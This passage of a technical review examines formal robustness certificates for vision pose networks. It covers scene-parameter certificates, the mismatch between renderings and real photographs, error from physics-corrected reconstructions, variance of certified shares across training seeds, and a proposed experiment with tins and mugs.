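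The guarantee holds only if the target is clearly visible and the true pose lies within the range that the boxes cover. The method uses an event-based camera, which responds to changes in brightness and produces images in which every pixel is either on or off. Noise may flip a limited share of the pixels, 1% for the road sign, but it must not switch off pixels along the target's edges. The team chose the 1% by measurement, so an unusually noisy image could fall outside the guarantee.

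### Training a network with a known error limit

Santa Cruz and colleagues also rely on a flat target of known shape, but they use it to train a network. Their geometric generative model is the pinhole projection written as a series of network layers. It renders a binary image of the target for any camera pose. Its parameters come from the camera and the target's geometry, so it needs no training. A second network then learns to recover the pose from the image.

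To limit the second network's error, they test it on a regular grid of poses. Suppose every pose lies within $\eta$ of a grid pose, and the largest error on the grid is $\epsilon$. Between grid poses, the image changes by at most $L_g$ times the change in pose, and the network's answer by at most $L_f$ times the change in the image. Poses up to $\delta$ apart may also produce identical images. Together this gives

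$$\text{error} \le \epsilon + (\eta + \delta)(L_g L_f + 1)$$

For example, if $\epsilon$ is 1 mm, $\eta$ is 0.5 mm, $\delta$ is 0.3 mm and $L_g L_f$ is 2, the error is at most 3.4 mm at every pose in the range. The limit is useful only if $L_g L_f$ is small and the grid is fine, and a fine grid over six pose parameters takes a lot of computation.

This formula assumes the target is alone in the picture. For cluttered scenes, Santa Cruz and colleagues add two steps before the pose estimate. A detector with its own guarantee uses bounds on the target's possible images to decide whether the target is present, and a spatial filter removes pixels from other objects. The error limit applies if the target is fully visible and the filtered image differs from the ideal one by no more than a fixed number of pixels. The limit should therefore still apply when a mug is well to the side of a road sign,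 but a mug that covers a corner of the sign breaks the first condition. Santa Cruz and colleagues report that estimates from real event-camera images of a traffic sign stayed within the certified limit.

### A stable estimate can be wrong

A network that is robust but wrong can pass the test used by Kouvaros and colleagues, because they compare each keypoint with the network's output for the unaltered image. A keypoint placed 5 pixels from the true runway corner passes if it stays there when the image is altered. Their certificates cover stability, so someone has to check correctness separately.

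As long as the object and the camera stay still, the total error is at most the error on the original image plus the certified limit on further drift. For example, if the original estimate is off by 3 mm and the certificate limits drift to 2 mm, the total error is at most 5 mm. Luo and colleagues include the original error in their requirement by comparing the result with the annotated keypoints, so their certificate covers correctness, provided the annotations are right. If a person marks the tin 2 pixels too wide, the reference depth is off by 2.5 cm.

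When the object moves, a stable estimate can be inaccurate. Suppose the tin slides 10 mm and a certificate guarantees that the estimate changes by no more than 2 mm. The error then changes by at least 8 mm between the two positions, so it must be at least 4 mm at one of them. A tighter guarantee would raise this minimum error.

The guarantees from Ladner and colleagues and from Santa Cruz and colleagues do apply to the true pose, but only if the target has the assumed shape. A wrong width shifts a guaranteed set just as it shifts a single estimate. If the tin is 10.2 cm wide but the program assumes exactly 10 cm, and the camera records a width of 82 pixels at 1 m, the set runs from 0.964 to 0.988 m and excludes the true depth of 1 m.

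## Checking the image model against a real camera

A certificate over scene parameters covers the images that the image model $g$ produces. A robot's camera records slightly different images, because the renderer may blur the tin's edge, miss a reflection on its lid or draw the table a little too dark. The proof applies to a photograph only if it lies in the certified image set. Checking this requires photographs of measured scenes.

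### How far reconstructions are from their reference images

The rendering bounds of Ji and colleagues assume that the reconstructed scene represents reality accurately. They report how closely each scene reproduces its reference images as a peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), a logarithmic score in decibels (dB) in which higher is better. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, it corresponds to a root-mean-square error of

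$$e = 10^{-\text{PSNR}/20}$$

The table converts their scores for five scenes to the usual scale of 255 steps.

| Scene | Splats: PSNR | Splats: error | NeRF: PSNR | NeRF: error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Street with trees | 31.06 dB | 7/255 | 22.41 dB | 19/255 |
| Airplane | 28.05 dB | 10/255 | 22.89 dB | 18/255 |
| Toy bulldozer | 25.60 dB | 13/255 | 21.38 dB | 22/255 |
| Airport | 18.83 dB | 29/255 | 20.83 dB | 23/255 |
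| Garden | 18.74 dB | 29/255 | 22.15 dB | 20/255 |

The garden is the only scene described as real-world, and its splat version has the lowest PSNR of the splat scenes. The splats are more accurate than the NeRF in seven of the nine scenes measured. The NeRF bounds were tighter in every comparison with splats, so in most scenes the tighter bounds are for the less accurate images.

### Why an average is not a limit

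A proof needs an error limit that holds at every pixel, but an average can hide a large local error, as it did with the mug that a generator failed to draw. Ji and colleagues computed bounds for the airplane at 80 by 80 pixels. In an image of that size, the PSNR would be 28 dB if ten pixels were black instead of white and the other 6,390 were exact.

Reconstruction errors tend to concentrate at edges, which a pose estimator relies on. Suppose a renderer draws the tin one pixel too far to the right in a 640 by 480 image and gets everything else right. If the tin is 100 pixels tall, 200 pixels are wrong by 0.6, or 153/255. The PSNR is still 36 dB, better than for any scene in the table. It would fall to the airplane's 28 dB only if the tin were drawn about 8.5 mm from its true position, well beyond a tolerance of 5 mm.

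### Adding a valid limit to the image set

Let $c(\theta)$ be the photograph that the camera takes of scene $\theta$. If the difference between $c(\theta)$ and $g(\theta)$ at pixel $p$ never exceeds $\eta_p$, then every photograph lies in the set

$$\{\, g(\theta) + \delta \;:\; \theta \in \Theta,\; |\delta_p| \le \eta_p \text{ for every pixel } p \,\}$$

This is the same construction as for sensor noise, with a separate limit for each pixel. A verifier can handle it without new software, but the larger set is harder to certify. A single limit of 10/255 for the whole image would exceed 8/255, the radius at which the CIFAR-10 classifiers in the 2026 competition had certified shares of about 35%. Those tests involved no movement.

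Misplaced edges need much larger limits. If the renderer can misplace each edge of the tin by half a pixel, the edge pixels need $\eta_p = 0.3$. Applying that limit to the whole image lets both the tin and the mug fade into the same uniform grey, so no classifier can pass. If only the edge pixels get this limit, most of the image stays intact, but the tin's width is still uncertain by a pixel. The image sets for a tin at 0.988 m, 81 pixels wide, and a tin at 1.013 m, 79 pixels wide, then both contain the same picture of a tin 80 pixels wide. The network gives one depth for that picture, so it must be wrong by at least 12.5 mm in one of the two scenes. No network can therefore be certified for a depth tolerance smaller than 12.5 mm.

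It is therefore better to treat geometric errors as scene parameters where possible. If the edges are in the wrong place because the tin's position or width is uncertain, the engineer can widen $\Theta$ and keep $\eta_p$ for noise and small colour errors. This adds cells instead of loosening the pixel bounds.

The limits have to come from measurements. For each held-out photograph, the engineer could divide its difference from the model's image at each pixel by a chosen scale, larger near edges, and record the largest result. If none of 300 independent photographs exceeds a limit fixed in advance, then with 95% confidence fewer than 1% of new photographs from the same source will exceed it. The proof about the network remains exact, but the claim that it covers the camera's images is statistical. A single glint on the tin could also push the limit close to 1 at some pixels. Glints have less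 effect if the engineer instead limits the number of wrong pixels, as some pose methods for binary images do.

### A certificate around the wrong position

Even a perfect renderer gives the wrong picture if the measured scene is wrong. As in the earlier example of the tin measured with a ruler, the measurement error uses up part of the certified range. If a certificate covers 10 mm either way around the estimated position, and the estimate may be off by 4 mm, only 6 mm of movement around the true position is guaranteed. In general, for a certified range $r$ and a measurement error of at most $e$,

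$$r_{\text{guaranteed}} = r - e$$

The loss multiplies with each uncertain coordinate. With 4 mm of error in each of the four coordinates of the tin and the mug, the guaranteed box is $0.6^4$, or 13%, of the certified volume. To guarantee the full 10 mm, the engineer must certify 14 mm, which requires $1.4^4 \approx 3.8$ times as many cells of the same size. For five objects with three parameters each, similar margins would multiply the number of cells by about 156.

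The subtraction is valid only if the error never exceeds 4 mm. If 4 mm is instead the standard deviation of a normally distributed error, the 6 mm guarantee holds for only about 68% of measurements, and in about 1.2% of them the tin is outside the certified range. The error can also come from the camera angle, since an angle that is wrong by 0.2 degrees shifts the tin's apparent position by 3.5 mm at 1 m.

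### Reconstructions that push objects apart

Measuring every object by hand is slow, so robotics researchers increasingly reconstruct scenes from video. *SimFoundry* (Ranawaka, Wong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that turns one video into a simulated scene. The system estimates depth, finds and cuts out each object, generates a complete three-dimensional shape for it and fits that shape to the measured points.

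Small errors in these fitted poses can make neighbouring objects overlap. SimFoundry therefore loads the scene into the physics simulator PyBullet, which pushes overlapping objects apart and lets everything settle, with all velocities reset to zero after each step. Ranawaka and colleagues acknowledge that the objects may drift from their fitted poses.

This drift can reduce the error or add to it. Suppose the tin and the mug touch, with their centres 90 mm apart, and the system places the tin 4 mm too close to the mug. If the correction moves each object 2 mm outwards, the tin's error falls from 4 to 2 mm, but the mug, which was correctly placed, is now off by 2 mm. The total squared error falls from 16 to 8 mm². Suppose instead that both positions are exact but the generated tin is 4 mm too wide. The shapes then overlap by 2 mm, and the correction moves each object 1 mm away from its true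 position.

Physical correction can also change the whole scene substantially. *Real-to-Sim for Highly Cluttered Environments via Physics-Consistent Inter-Object Reasoning* (Xiang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) reconstructs a pile of objects from a single colour and depth image. The method works out which objects support which and removes overlaps between them. It then adjusts each object's pose, mass, centre of mass and friction until the object stays still in a simulator.

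The test used 40 simulated tabletop scenes with 4 to 15 objects each, drawn from two object collections. An object counted as stable if it moved less than 5 cm and turned less than 5 degrees. The Chamfer distance in the table measures how far apart the reconstructed and true surfaces are.

| Objects and method | Stable objects | Chamfer distance |
|---|---|---|
| Google Scanned Objects, no correction | 51.4% | 19.7 mm |
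| Google Scanned Objects, overlaps removed | 58.3% | 24.1 mm |
| Google Scanned Objects, full correction | 85.7% | 30.8 mm |
| YCB objects, no correction | 48.8% | 24.7 mm |
| YCB objects, overlaps removed | 61.4% | 25.7 mm |
| YCB objects, full correction | 89.3% | 43.0 mm |

The corrected scenes are much more stable but clearly less accurate. Xiang and colleagues explain that the generated shapes can look plausible but differ substantially from the real ones, so the optimiser has to move objects away from the best geometric fit to make them stable. They found the same pattern with real 3D-printed objects. They had no true poses for these, so they measured only how far the observed points lay from the reconstruction. Correction increased this distance from 20.0 to 36.3 mm for one collection and from 21.3 to 39.7 mm for the other.

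They consider the trade worthwhile for collecting robot training data, since an unstable scene can blow up in the simulator.

For a certificate, accurate positions matter more than avoiding overlap between objects. An overlap of 1 mm barely changes the image, whereas a tin 15 mm from its true position is outside a 10 mm range. Chamfer distances include errors in shape as well as position, but distances of 20 to 40 mm are still a poor basis for certifying 10 mm. It is sensible to centre the certificate on an independently measured pose, and to treat a large physical correction as a warning that a pose or a shape is wrong.

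Across 12 scenes, SimFoundry's automatic output had F1 scores of 0.81 to 0.92, and three minutes of manual adjustment per object raised them to 0.93–0.99. The F1 score combines the share of the reconstructed surface that lies close to the real one with the share of the real surface that the reconstruction recovers. It has no unit, so even a score of 0.99 doesn't give a limit in millimetres on the reconstruction error.

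Comparing pictures can miss such errors too. Ranawaka and colleagues warn that the scale of a scene recovered from a single camera may not match reality. A tin 10.5 cm wide at 1.05 m has the same 80-pixel image as the real tin at 1 m, so the rendering would match the photograph even though the recorded depth was wrong by 5 cm. Photographs from a second, measured position would reveal the mistake.

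SimFoundry's main validation compares robots' success rates in simulation with those on real robots, instead of comparing images. Over seven tasks and five types of policy, the two rates had an average correlation of 0.911. This supports using the simulator to choose between policies, but it does not show that the rates agree, since a simulator whose rates were always 20 percentage points too high would have a correlation of 1.

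### Matching photographs with renderings

*AdvScene* (Yuan and Zhang, 2026) tests whether a network behaves the same way on photographs and renderings of the same scene. It studies adversarial patches, which are printed patterns that make a classifier give a label the attacker chose. The physical test used seven scenes, each with one object, such as a stop sign, laptop or book, and about 305 images per scene.

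For each scene, they photographed the clean object from many sides and reconstructed it with Gaussian splats. They designed a patch for one view, added it to the splat scene, and stuck a printed copy on the real object. Then they photographed the object from new positions, estimated the camera's pose for each photograph, and rendered the splat scene from the same pose. As a baseline, they warped the flat patch to fit each view and pasted it onto a clean rendering.

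The table shows how often the patch fooled the classifier, a vision transformer, in percent.

| Distance | Viewing angle | Photographs | Splat scene | Pasted patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 m | Under 15° | 62.57 | 58.55 | 50.02 |
| Under 1 m | Over 45° | 0.19 | 0.00 | 59.85 |
| 1 to 3 m | Under 15° | 60.71 | 63.74 | 44.47 |
| Over 3 m | Under 15° | 24.70 | 42.17 | 13.89 |
| Over 3 m | 15° to 45° | 20.24 | 34.79 | 8.33 |
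| All | All | 45.26 | 45.96 | 51.72 |

Yuan and Zhang define consistency as 100% minus the difference between the two rates, which gives 99.30% overall for the splat scene. Because this compares rates instead of paired images, the score would be the same even if the patch never succeeded in both images of a pair. Its success in 45.26% of the photographs and 45.96% of the renderings would then mean that the outcomes disagreed in 91% of the pairs. Consistency can also be much lower for some views than it is overall. For the pasted patch, it is 93.54% overall but only 40.34% for close, oblique views.

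Within 3 m, the splat scene's rate was within 5.3 percentage points of the physical rate at every range of angles. Beyond 3 m, consistency fell to between 82.5% and 85.5%, probably because the object covers fewer pixels and errors in the reconstruction or camera pose matter more. Yuan and Zhang therefore concentrate on near and medium distances in their later experiments. Those experiments test two object detectors only on renderings, so the physical check does not cover them.

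A pass supports the claim that renderings predict how often this classifier fails on similar objects within 3 m. It doesn't show that any photograph lies inside a certified image set. The clean renderings differed from the photographs by 0.137 on average, which is about 35/255 if the figure is a mean absolute difference on a scale from 0 to 1. Success rates can evidently agree even when pixel values differ too much for a useful per-pixel limit.

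The matched design could be adapted to pose certificates by comparing the outputs for each pair. If $\hat\theta$ is the recorded position and $c$ the photograph, the true error satisfies

$$|f(c) - \theta| \;\le\; |f(g(\hat\theta)) - \hat\theta| \;+\; |f(c) - f(g(\hat\theta))| \;+\; |\hat\theta - \theta|$$

The certificate limits the first term, matched pairs measure the second, and the accuracy of the measuring equipment limits the third. Suppose the certified limit is 3 mm, the largest difference in 300 independent pairs is 0.8 mm, and the recorded positions are accurate to 1 mm. With 95% confidence, the error is then at most 4.8 mm for at least 99% of new photographs from the same source. This avoids the per-pixel limit, but the engineer has to repeat the comparison for every network.

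### Testing a vision system in a new environment

*Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (Peper, Miao and colleagues, 2025) presents a three-step method that leaves out the image model and describes only how often the vision system makes each error.

1. **Abstraction.** They divide the possible states of the system into tiles and collect state estimates in each one. From these they compute a confidence interval for the probability of each possible estimate.
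2. **Verification.** A program called a model checker assumes the worst probabilities within the intervals and computes a lower bound, $1-\beta$, on the chance that the system completes its task safely.
3. **Validation.** They collect new estimates in another environment and compute the probability, $1-\gamma$, that the error rates there still lie within the original intervals.

The result is a nested guarantee: with confidence $1-\gamma$, the system in the new environment is safe with a probability of at least $1-\beta$.

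A simplified version for the tin has one tile, and each estimate is either within 5 mm or not. If 90 of 100 laboratory estimates are within 5 mm, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate is 82.4% to 95.1%. Suppose 45 of 50 estimates in a new kitchen are also within 5 mm. If we assume beforehand that all success rates are equally likely, the probability that the kitchen's rate lies in that interval is about 87%. If only 30 of the 50 estimates are within 5 mm, the probability is practically zero.

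Peper and colleagues tested the method on two simulated systems. In one, an agent moves to a target and has only noisy estimates of the target's position. They divided the 12 by 12 area into 576 tiles and collected 200 estimates in each. The validation score was between 0.65 and 0.78 in four test environments similar to the original, and 0.0000 in ten environments where they shifted the estimates by 2.45 to 3.00 units. In those ten, the agent's success rate fell from 100% to between 2.5% and 50.5%.

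The separation is perfect, but the shifts are large. A shift of 2.45 units is about 8 cm when scaled to the 40 cm area of the table. Peper and colleagues excluded smaller shifts because they couldn't say conclusively whether those environments were outside the original model. The test therefore provides no evidence that the method would detect a sagging camera bracket that shifts every estimate by 5 mm.

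The scores also don't measure the confidence that the nested guarantee needs, which is confidence that the error rates in all the tiles lie within their intervals at once. The scores are medians over the tiles, so almost half of the tiles could score zero without changing the result. If the tiles were independent and each scored 99%, the chance that all 576 met the requirement would be only 0.3%. The median can signal a changed environment, and a pass means that the new data look compatible with the old model in at least half of the tiles.

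The second system, a small car that must climb out of a valley, does estimate its position from images, but those are also simulated. The method doesn't require simulation, though. An engineer could put the tin at measured positions in a real kitchen and collect the network's estimates there, so the data would include the effects of reflections and shadows that a renderer gets wrong. The result would describe how often errors occur within each tile, so unlike a scene certificate, it could not guarantee that every position is free of errors. Peper and colleagues consider NeRFs and Gaussian splats promising for photorealistic simulation, but say that whether such representations are sound is still an open question.

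## Measuring whether certified robustness tracks configuration error

As of October 2026, no published study appears to have compared certificates with pose errors under changed object arrangements. If an engineer can certify one pose network for the tin in far more scenes than another, it is not known whether that network will also make smaller position errors after somebody rearranges the table.

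A few papers come close to making this measurement. *COBRA* (2024) compares a confidence score for a pose with the average distance by which that pose misplaces points on the object. It generates test poses by adding noise to the points' image positions and solving PnP again, so the true error of each pose is known. A confidence score isn't a guarantee, but the same design would work for certificates. *Certifiable 3D Object Pose Estimation* (2022) plots pose error and the fraction of estimates it can certify as noise increases, but each certificate checks a single estimate rather than covering a set of images. *F2G-Pose* (2026) finds that noisy depth readings harm a pose network's performance more than changed lighting does, but it computes no certificates.

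The closest evidence comes from Ji and colleagues, who ran three kinds of network on their bounded images of splat and NeRF scenes. They divided a range of camera positions into cells, then counted the cells where each network was correct on sampled images and the cells where CROWN could prove it correct on every image.

### Certified and correct shares

The classifier was a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, and the camera circled each object once at a fixed distance and height. For the splat scenes, Ji and colleagues cut the circle into 62,832 cells of about 0.006 degrees, or 0.1 mm of travel if the camera circled the tin at 1 m. The airplane splat took 19 hours. The NeRF cells were 20 times as wide as the splat cells.

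The pose estimator was based on GateNet, a network built for drone racing, and the camera moved in a straight line. A cell passed if the position error stayed below "20%" of the true value, but the paper does not specify which value. If it is the camera's distance from the object, the tolerance would be 20 cm for the tin at 1 m and about 1.6 m for the truck splat scene, where the distance was 7.8 m. The camera's range of movement in the truck scene was only 1 m, so a network that ignored the image and always reported the middle of the range would pass in every cell. The trained estimator passed in 37.6% of them, so either the tolerance was tighter than this or the estimator was poor.

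For the detector, a cell passed if some box kept a confidence above a threshold. The requirement did not limit where the box was.

| Task | Scene | Correct on samples | Certified | Certified as a share of correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | Airplane, splats | 96.0% | 74.5% | 78% |
| Classification | Car, splats | 96.3% | 76.7% | 80% |
| Classification | Truck, splats | 71.8% | 31.9% | 44% |
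| Classification | Airplane, NeRF | 25.6% | 22.8% | 89% |
| Classification | Car, NeRF | 75.9% | 42.1% | 55% |
| Pose | Airplane, splats | 52.4% | 23.3% | 44% |
| Pose | Truck, splats | 37.6% | 22.2% | 59% |
| Pose | Airplane, NeRF | 46.7% | 37.2% | 80% |
| Pose | Truck, NeRF | 75.1% | 70.0% | 93% |
| Detection | Airplane, splats | 81.5% | 51.4% | 63% |
| Detection | Truck, splats | 47.2% | 42.4% | 90% |
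| Detection | Airplane, NeRF | 92.2% | 80.4% | 87% |
| Detection | Truck, NeRF | 100.0% | 71.0% | 71% |

The certified and sampled shares appear to rise together. Across the four pose results, their rank correlation is 0.8, where 1 means identical order. It is also 0.8 for detection, and the five classification results have the same order on both measures.

Four cases are very few, though. Two unrelated rankings of four items reach a correlation of 0.8 or more one time in six. The cases also differ in almost everything. For pose estimation, the camera was 174 m from the airplane and had a 6 m range of movement in the splat scene, but was 40 m away with a 20 m range in the NeRF scene. The detector had to exceed a confidence of about 0.45 in the splat scenes but only 0.12 in the NeRF scenes. In all of these tests, only the camera moved.

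### Agreement that soundness forces

A sound verifier never certifies a cell in which the network fails on a sampled image. The share of cells it certifies therefore can't exceed the share in which the network is correct on every sampled image, so a network that is rarely correct must have a low certified share.

The verifier can certify only correct cells, and this alone produces a correlation between the certified and sampled shares. Suppose the sampled shares of many networks are spread evenly between 0 and 100%, and for each network the verifier certifies a random fraction of the correct cells, unrelated to any property of the network. The correlation between the two shares would still be about 0.65.

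One way to avoid this is to compare one network's certificates with another's errors. In the four scenes that Ji and colleagues used for both tasks, the rank correlation between the certified share for detection and the sampled share for pose is 0.4. The airplane NeRF has the highest certified share for detection and the second-lowest sampled share for pose. This is weak evidence too, because the camera's range in that scene was 3.5 m for detection and 20 m for pose.

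Both shares also count only passes and failures at one tolerance, so a network whose error exceeds the tolerance by 1 mm gets the same score as one whose error exceeds it by 1 m. An experiment has to record the configuration error itself to test whether certificates track it.

### An experiment with tins and mugs

The experiment needs many networks, many arrangements and two certified radii for each pairing of a network with an arrangement. Fifty networks would be a reasonable start, with ten random seeds for each of five training methods. The seed determines the initial weights and the order of the training images. Each network estimates the tin's position from one image. An exact image model renders 200 physically feasible arrangements of the tin and the mug.

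Let $\theta_i$ describe arrangement $i$, let $p(\theta)$ be the tin's true position in scene $\theta$, and let $\tau$ be the tolerance, for example 5 mm. The pixel-norm radius is the largest $\epsilon$ for which

$$|f(x) - p(\theta_i)| \le \tau \quad \text{for every } x \text{ with } \|x - g(\theta_i)\|_\infty \le \epsilon$$

The scene radius is the largest distance $\rho$ for which

$$|f(g(\theta)) - p(\theta)| \le \tau \quad \text{for every feasible } \theta \text{ in which no object has moved more than } \rho$$

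The verifier can find either radius by binary search, trying a larger value after a proof and a smaller one otherwise. With six tests for each of the two radii, 50 networks and 200 arrangements need 120,000 tests, which take 83 days at one minute each, or about four days on 20 machines. The scene radius will take longer if each test has to be split into cells. The method of Durand and colleagues could add a third radius, for camera movement, if the scene were a flat label.

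The outcome is the worst pose error over, say, 1,000 sampled rearrangements of each scene. The rearrangements must lie outside the certified sets, because otherwise the certificates' soundness would again guarantee part of the correlation. A simple way to ensure this is to stop the search for scene radii at 5 mm and use only rearrangements in which at least one object has moved between 5 and 50 mm. Any correlation must then come from the network's behaviour.

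The tolerance also matters, because if the verifier certifies nearly every scene, or almost none, the radii hardly vary and can't predict anything. Luo and Liu found that the share of scenes certified can fall steeply as the tolerance tightens, so a small pilot run should be used to find a tolerance that avoids both extremes.

The two radii must also vary separately, or we can't tell which one matters. Specialised training can help separate them. In *A Closer Look at Robustness to L-infinity and Spatial Perturbations* (2022), even networks trained with the best method for both kinds of change did not match networks specialised for one kind in most settings. The five training methods should therefore include one that targets only pixel changes and one that targets only moved objects.

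### Controlling for clean error, size and occlusion

A network that is already wrong by 4 mm on the original image has little room left before it exceeds 5 mm. If its output changes by at most $L$ millimetres per unit of brightness change, and $e_0$ is its error on the original image (the clean error), then the pixel radius is roughly

$$\epsilon \approx \frac{\tau - e_0}{L}$$

If $L$ is 0.5 mm per 1/255 of brightness, a clean error of 1 mm gives a radius of 8/255, and a clean error of 4 mm gives a radius of 2/255. The radius would then predict later errors partly because it depends on the clean error, which takes one run of the network to measure.

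The object's size in the image could also make certified radii and errors correlate, even if neither affects the other. Ji and colleagues found cells easier to certify where the object filled much of the image, and depth estimates are more accurate when the object appears larger.

A regression can separate these influences:

$$\log E = b_0 + b_1\,\epsilon + b_2\,\rho + c_1\,e_0 + c_2\,s + c_3\,h$$

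Here $E$ is the worst sampled error, $s$ the tin's width in pixels and $h$ the hidden fraction of the tin. Dividing $\epsilon$ and $\rho$ by their standard deviations makes $b_1$ and $b_2$ directly comparable, and a negative value means that a larger radius goes with smaller errors. For a better test, the researchers fit the formula to 40 networks, predict the errors of the other ten, and check how much each radius improves on a formula with only clean error, size and occlusion. Taori and colleagues made a similar correction when they subtracted the accuracy expected of ordinary networks.

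The following invented numbers illustrate how three networks might perform on 200 scenes each. A scene counts as certified if its pixel radius is at least 2/255.

| Network (invented) | Pixel-certified scenes | Of these, over 5 mm | Other scenes | Of these, over 5 mm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 160 | 48 (30%) | 40 | 12 (30%) |
| B | 120 | 17 (14%) | 80 | 37 (46%) |
| C | 40 | 2 (5%) | 160 | 8 (5%) |

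Network A has the largest share of certified scenes but also the highest overall failure rate, 30%, so choosing a network by its certified share would select the one that fails most often. Network C has the smallest certified share and the lowest failure rate of the three, 5%.

Within network B, certificates seem useful, because certified scenes fail much less often. But suppose the tin is near the camera in 120 of its scenes and far away in 80:

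| Network B (invented) | Certified | Over 5 mm | Not certified | Over 5 mm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tin near | 100 | 5 (5%) | 20 | 1 (5%) |
| Tin far | 20 | 12 (60%) | 60 | 36 (60%) |

At either distance, certification does not predict the failure rate. The difference in the first table arose because near tins are easier to certify and to locate. The engineer could have predicted the failures from distance alone.

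The example also shows why the study has to analyse scenes within a network separately from differences between networks, because a radius might identify a network's difficult scenes and still be useless for choosing a network. Results from Alhamoud and colleagues give some support for this in classifiers. On PACS, ordinary training gave 1.6% accuracy under attack in the familiar styles, while two methods of training against attacks gave 76.0% and 79.9%. On clean images in the unfamiliar style, the order was reversed, at 80.2%, 75.3% and 72.3%. The robust networks were also a little less accurate in the familiar styles, but this explains only part of the gap, since the loss from familiar to unfamiliar styles grew from 14.5 to 17.5 and 18.8 points. Two of the other three datasets showed the same order.

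The study covers 50 networks with 200 scenes each, which gives 10,000 pairs of radius and error. But the sample size for comparing networks is 50, which gives an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of about 0.39 at the 5% significance level.

### Loose bounds and undecided cells

The largest radius a verifier can prove may be far below the true one. In Luo and Liu's airplane tests, one method certified 99% of the images and another certified none, although the network, images and tolerance were the same. A study that used only the second method would find no relation between certification and configuration error.

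Looseness does more harm when it varies with the scene. In the same tests, at a tolerance of 5 degrees and 10 m, the joint method certified between 98% and 100% of pictures however many objects were added beside the airplane. When the objects covered parts of the airplane, the certified share fell from 93.3% with one object to 46.8% with four. Yet in all four cases every picture passed the sampled test, which tried 100 random blends per picture. Luo and Liu suggest that the network concentrates on the airplane and so is more vulnerable to changes there. That may be right, but they also report that the computed sets of possible outputs were much larger for these pictures.

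A mug that partly covers the tin may loosen the bounds and, for unrelated reasons, make the tin harder to locate. The certified radius would then shrink in the same scenes in which the error grows, so the two could correlate without being directly related. This is the main reason to include the hidden fraction $h$ in the regression.

A related problem is that a certified error limit can rise while the measured error stays the same. In the earlier example of the limit from Santa Cruz and colleagues, raising the product of the Lipschitz constants from 2 to 10 would raise the limit from 3.4 to 9.8 mm, but the largest error measured on the grid would still be 1 mm. The limit also includes that measured error, so correlating the limit with errors on the same grid would partly correlate the measured error with itself.

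Results that the verifier leaves undecided should stay in the data. Suppose the verifier proves network A robust at a radius of 2/255 and finds a counterexample at 6/255, while for network B the corresponding radii are 3/255 and 4/255. B has the larger proved radius, but A's true radius could be anywhere from 2/255 to 6/255 and B's is between 3/255 and 4/255, so we don't know which network is more robust. Recording both ends of each interval preserves this uncertainty. Dropping undecided results would probably remove the difficult scenes, and counting them as failures would make a network look less robust when the verifier was only slow.

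Running a second verifier on a subset of the scenes would help show whether the correlation with pose error comes from loose bounds. If the correlation disappears when the bounds get tighter, loose bounds caused it.

### Certified shares across training seeds

In *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, Le and Cao (2026) trained a small ResNet on MNIST digits ten times, changing only the random seed. They stopped each run at 99.4% accuracy, then used α,β-CROWN to verify each network on the same 100 images, allowing five minutes per image. They did the same for a network that detects frost in small greyscale images of the Martian surface, stopping training at 84% accuracy.

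| Dataset | Pixel radius | Mean certified share | Standard deviation across seeds | Correlation between halves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.006 | 81.6% | 22.3 points | 0.989 |
| MNIST | 0.007 | 54.3% | 28.9 points | 0.986 |
| MNIST | 0.008 | 22.3% | 20.5 points | 0.966 |
| Mars frost | 0.0003 | 77.3% | 6.0 points | 0.834 |
| Mars frost | 0.0006 | 62.1% | 5.9 points | 0.311 |
| Mars frost | 0.0009 | 39.1% | 11.8 points | 0.733 |

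The MNIST networks' accuracies had a standard deviation of only 0.057 points, but their certified shares differed by up to 83 points. Le and Cao also examined 11 papers that claim improvements in certified robustness. The largest claimed improvement was 9.85 points, and none of the papers gave a confidence interval.

The last column comes from splitting the 100 images into two halves and checking whether the seeds with high certified shares in one half also had them in the other. On MNIST they did, so the differences between seeds come from the networks rather than from the choice of test images. On the Mars pictures the correlation was as low as 0.311, but with only ten networks this is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.4 to 0.8. Each half also contained only 50 images. The claim that high-scoring seeds don't keep their advantage on new Mars pictures is therefore much less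 secure than the finding that seeds matter.

The certified shares count successful proofs, so a low share may mean a fragile network or one that α,β-CROWN could not finish verifying in five minutes. This distinction matters when testing whether the shares track pose error, because if changing the seed mainly affects how easy a network is to verify, the shares will vary widely while pose errors stay the same.

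Comparing training methods with one seed each would be nearly useless if pose networks vary as much as these classifiers. With a standard deviation of 28.9 points, the difference between two networks trained by the same method would have a standard deviation of 41 points. With ten seeds per method, the standard deviation of the difference between the averages would fall to 13 points, and reducing it to 5 points would take 67 seeds per method. Each certificate would still be valid for the network it was computed for.

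Comparing networks trained from different seeds also makes it easier to control for clean error, because the ten MNIST networks had nearly identical accuracy but very different certified shares. If ten pose networks behaved the same way, researchers could sort them by certified radius and check whether those with larger radii made smaller errors. Nobody has shown that pose networks vary this much, and the images in both of these datasets are only 28 by 28 pixels.

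### Results that would count for or against tracking

Researchers should set the criteria before they see the data. Scene certificates track configuration error if a larger scene radius predicts a smaller worst error in networks and arrangements not used to fit the formula, after controlling for clean error, size and occlusion. The relationship should also hold among networks trained by the same method with different seeds, and when a different verifier is used. Otherwise it may reflect a training method that improves both quantities, or one verifier's loose bounds.

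Pixel-norm certificates have to meet the same standard. If the pixel radius predicts errors about as well as the scene radius, engineers can use it to choose networks, and it takes less computation because it doesn't require a model of how objects move. If only the scene radius predicts errors, published pixel-norm results can't be used to predict how well a pose network will work when the objects on a table are rearranged. If neither radius improves on predictions made from clean error, size and occlusion, engineers should choose networks by testing them and use certificates only for the scenes they cover.

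Showing that certified robustness does not track configuration error takes more data than failing to detect a correlation. If the observed correlation across 50 networks is zero, the true correlation could still be as large as about 0.28 in either direction. Narrowing this to 0.2 takes about 100 networks. A single scene with a large pixel radius and a 30 mm error after the tin moves is enough to refute the stronger claim that a pixel-norm certificate guarantees accurate positions after a rearrangement, but a correlation can hold despite many such exceptions.

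A positive result on rendered images would also need a check with a real camera. Ten of the networks and a few dozen measured arrangements would be enough to see whether ranking the networks by worst error gives roughly the same order on photographs as on renderings. If it doesn't, the radii may predict errors in rendered scenes but not on the actual table.
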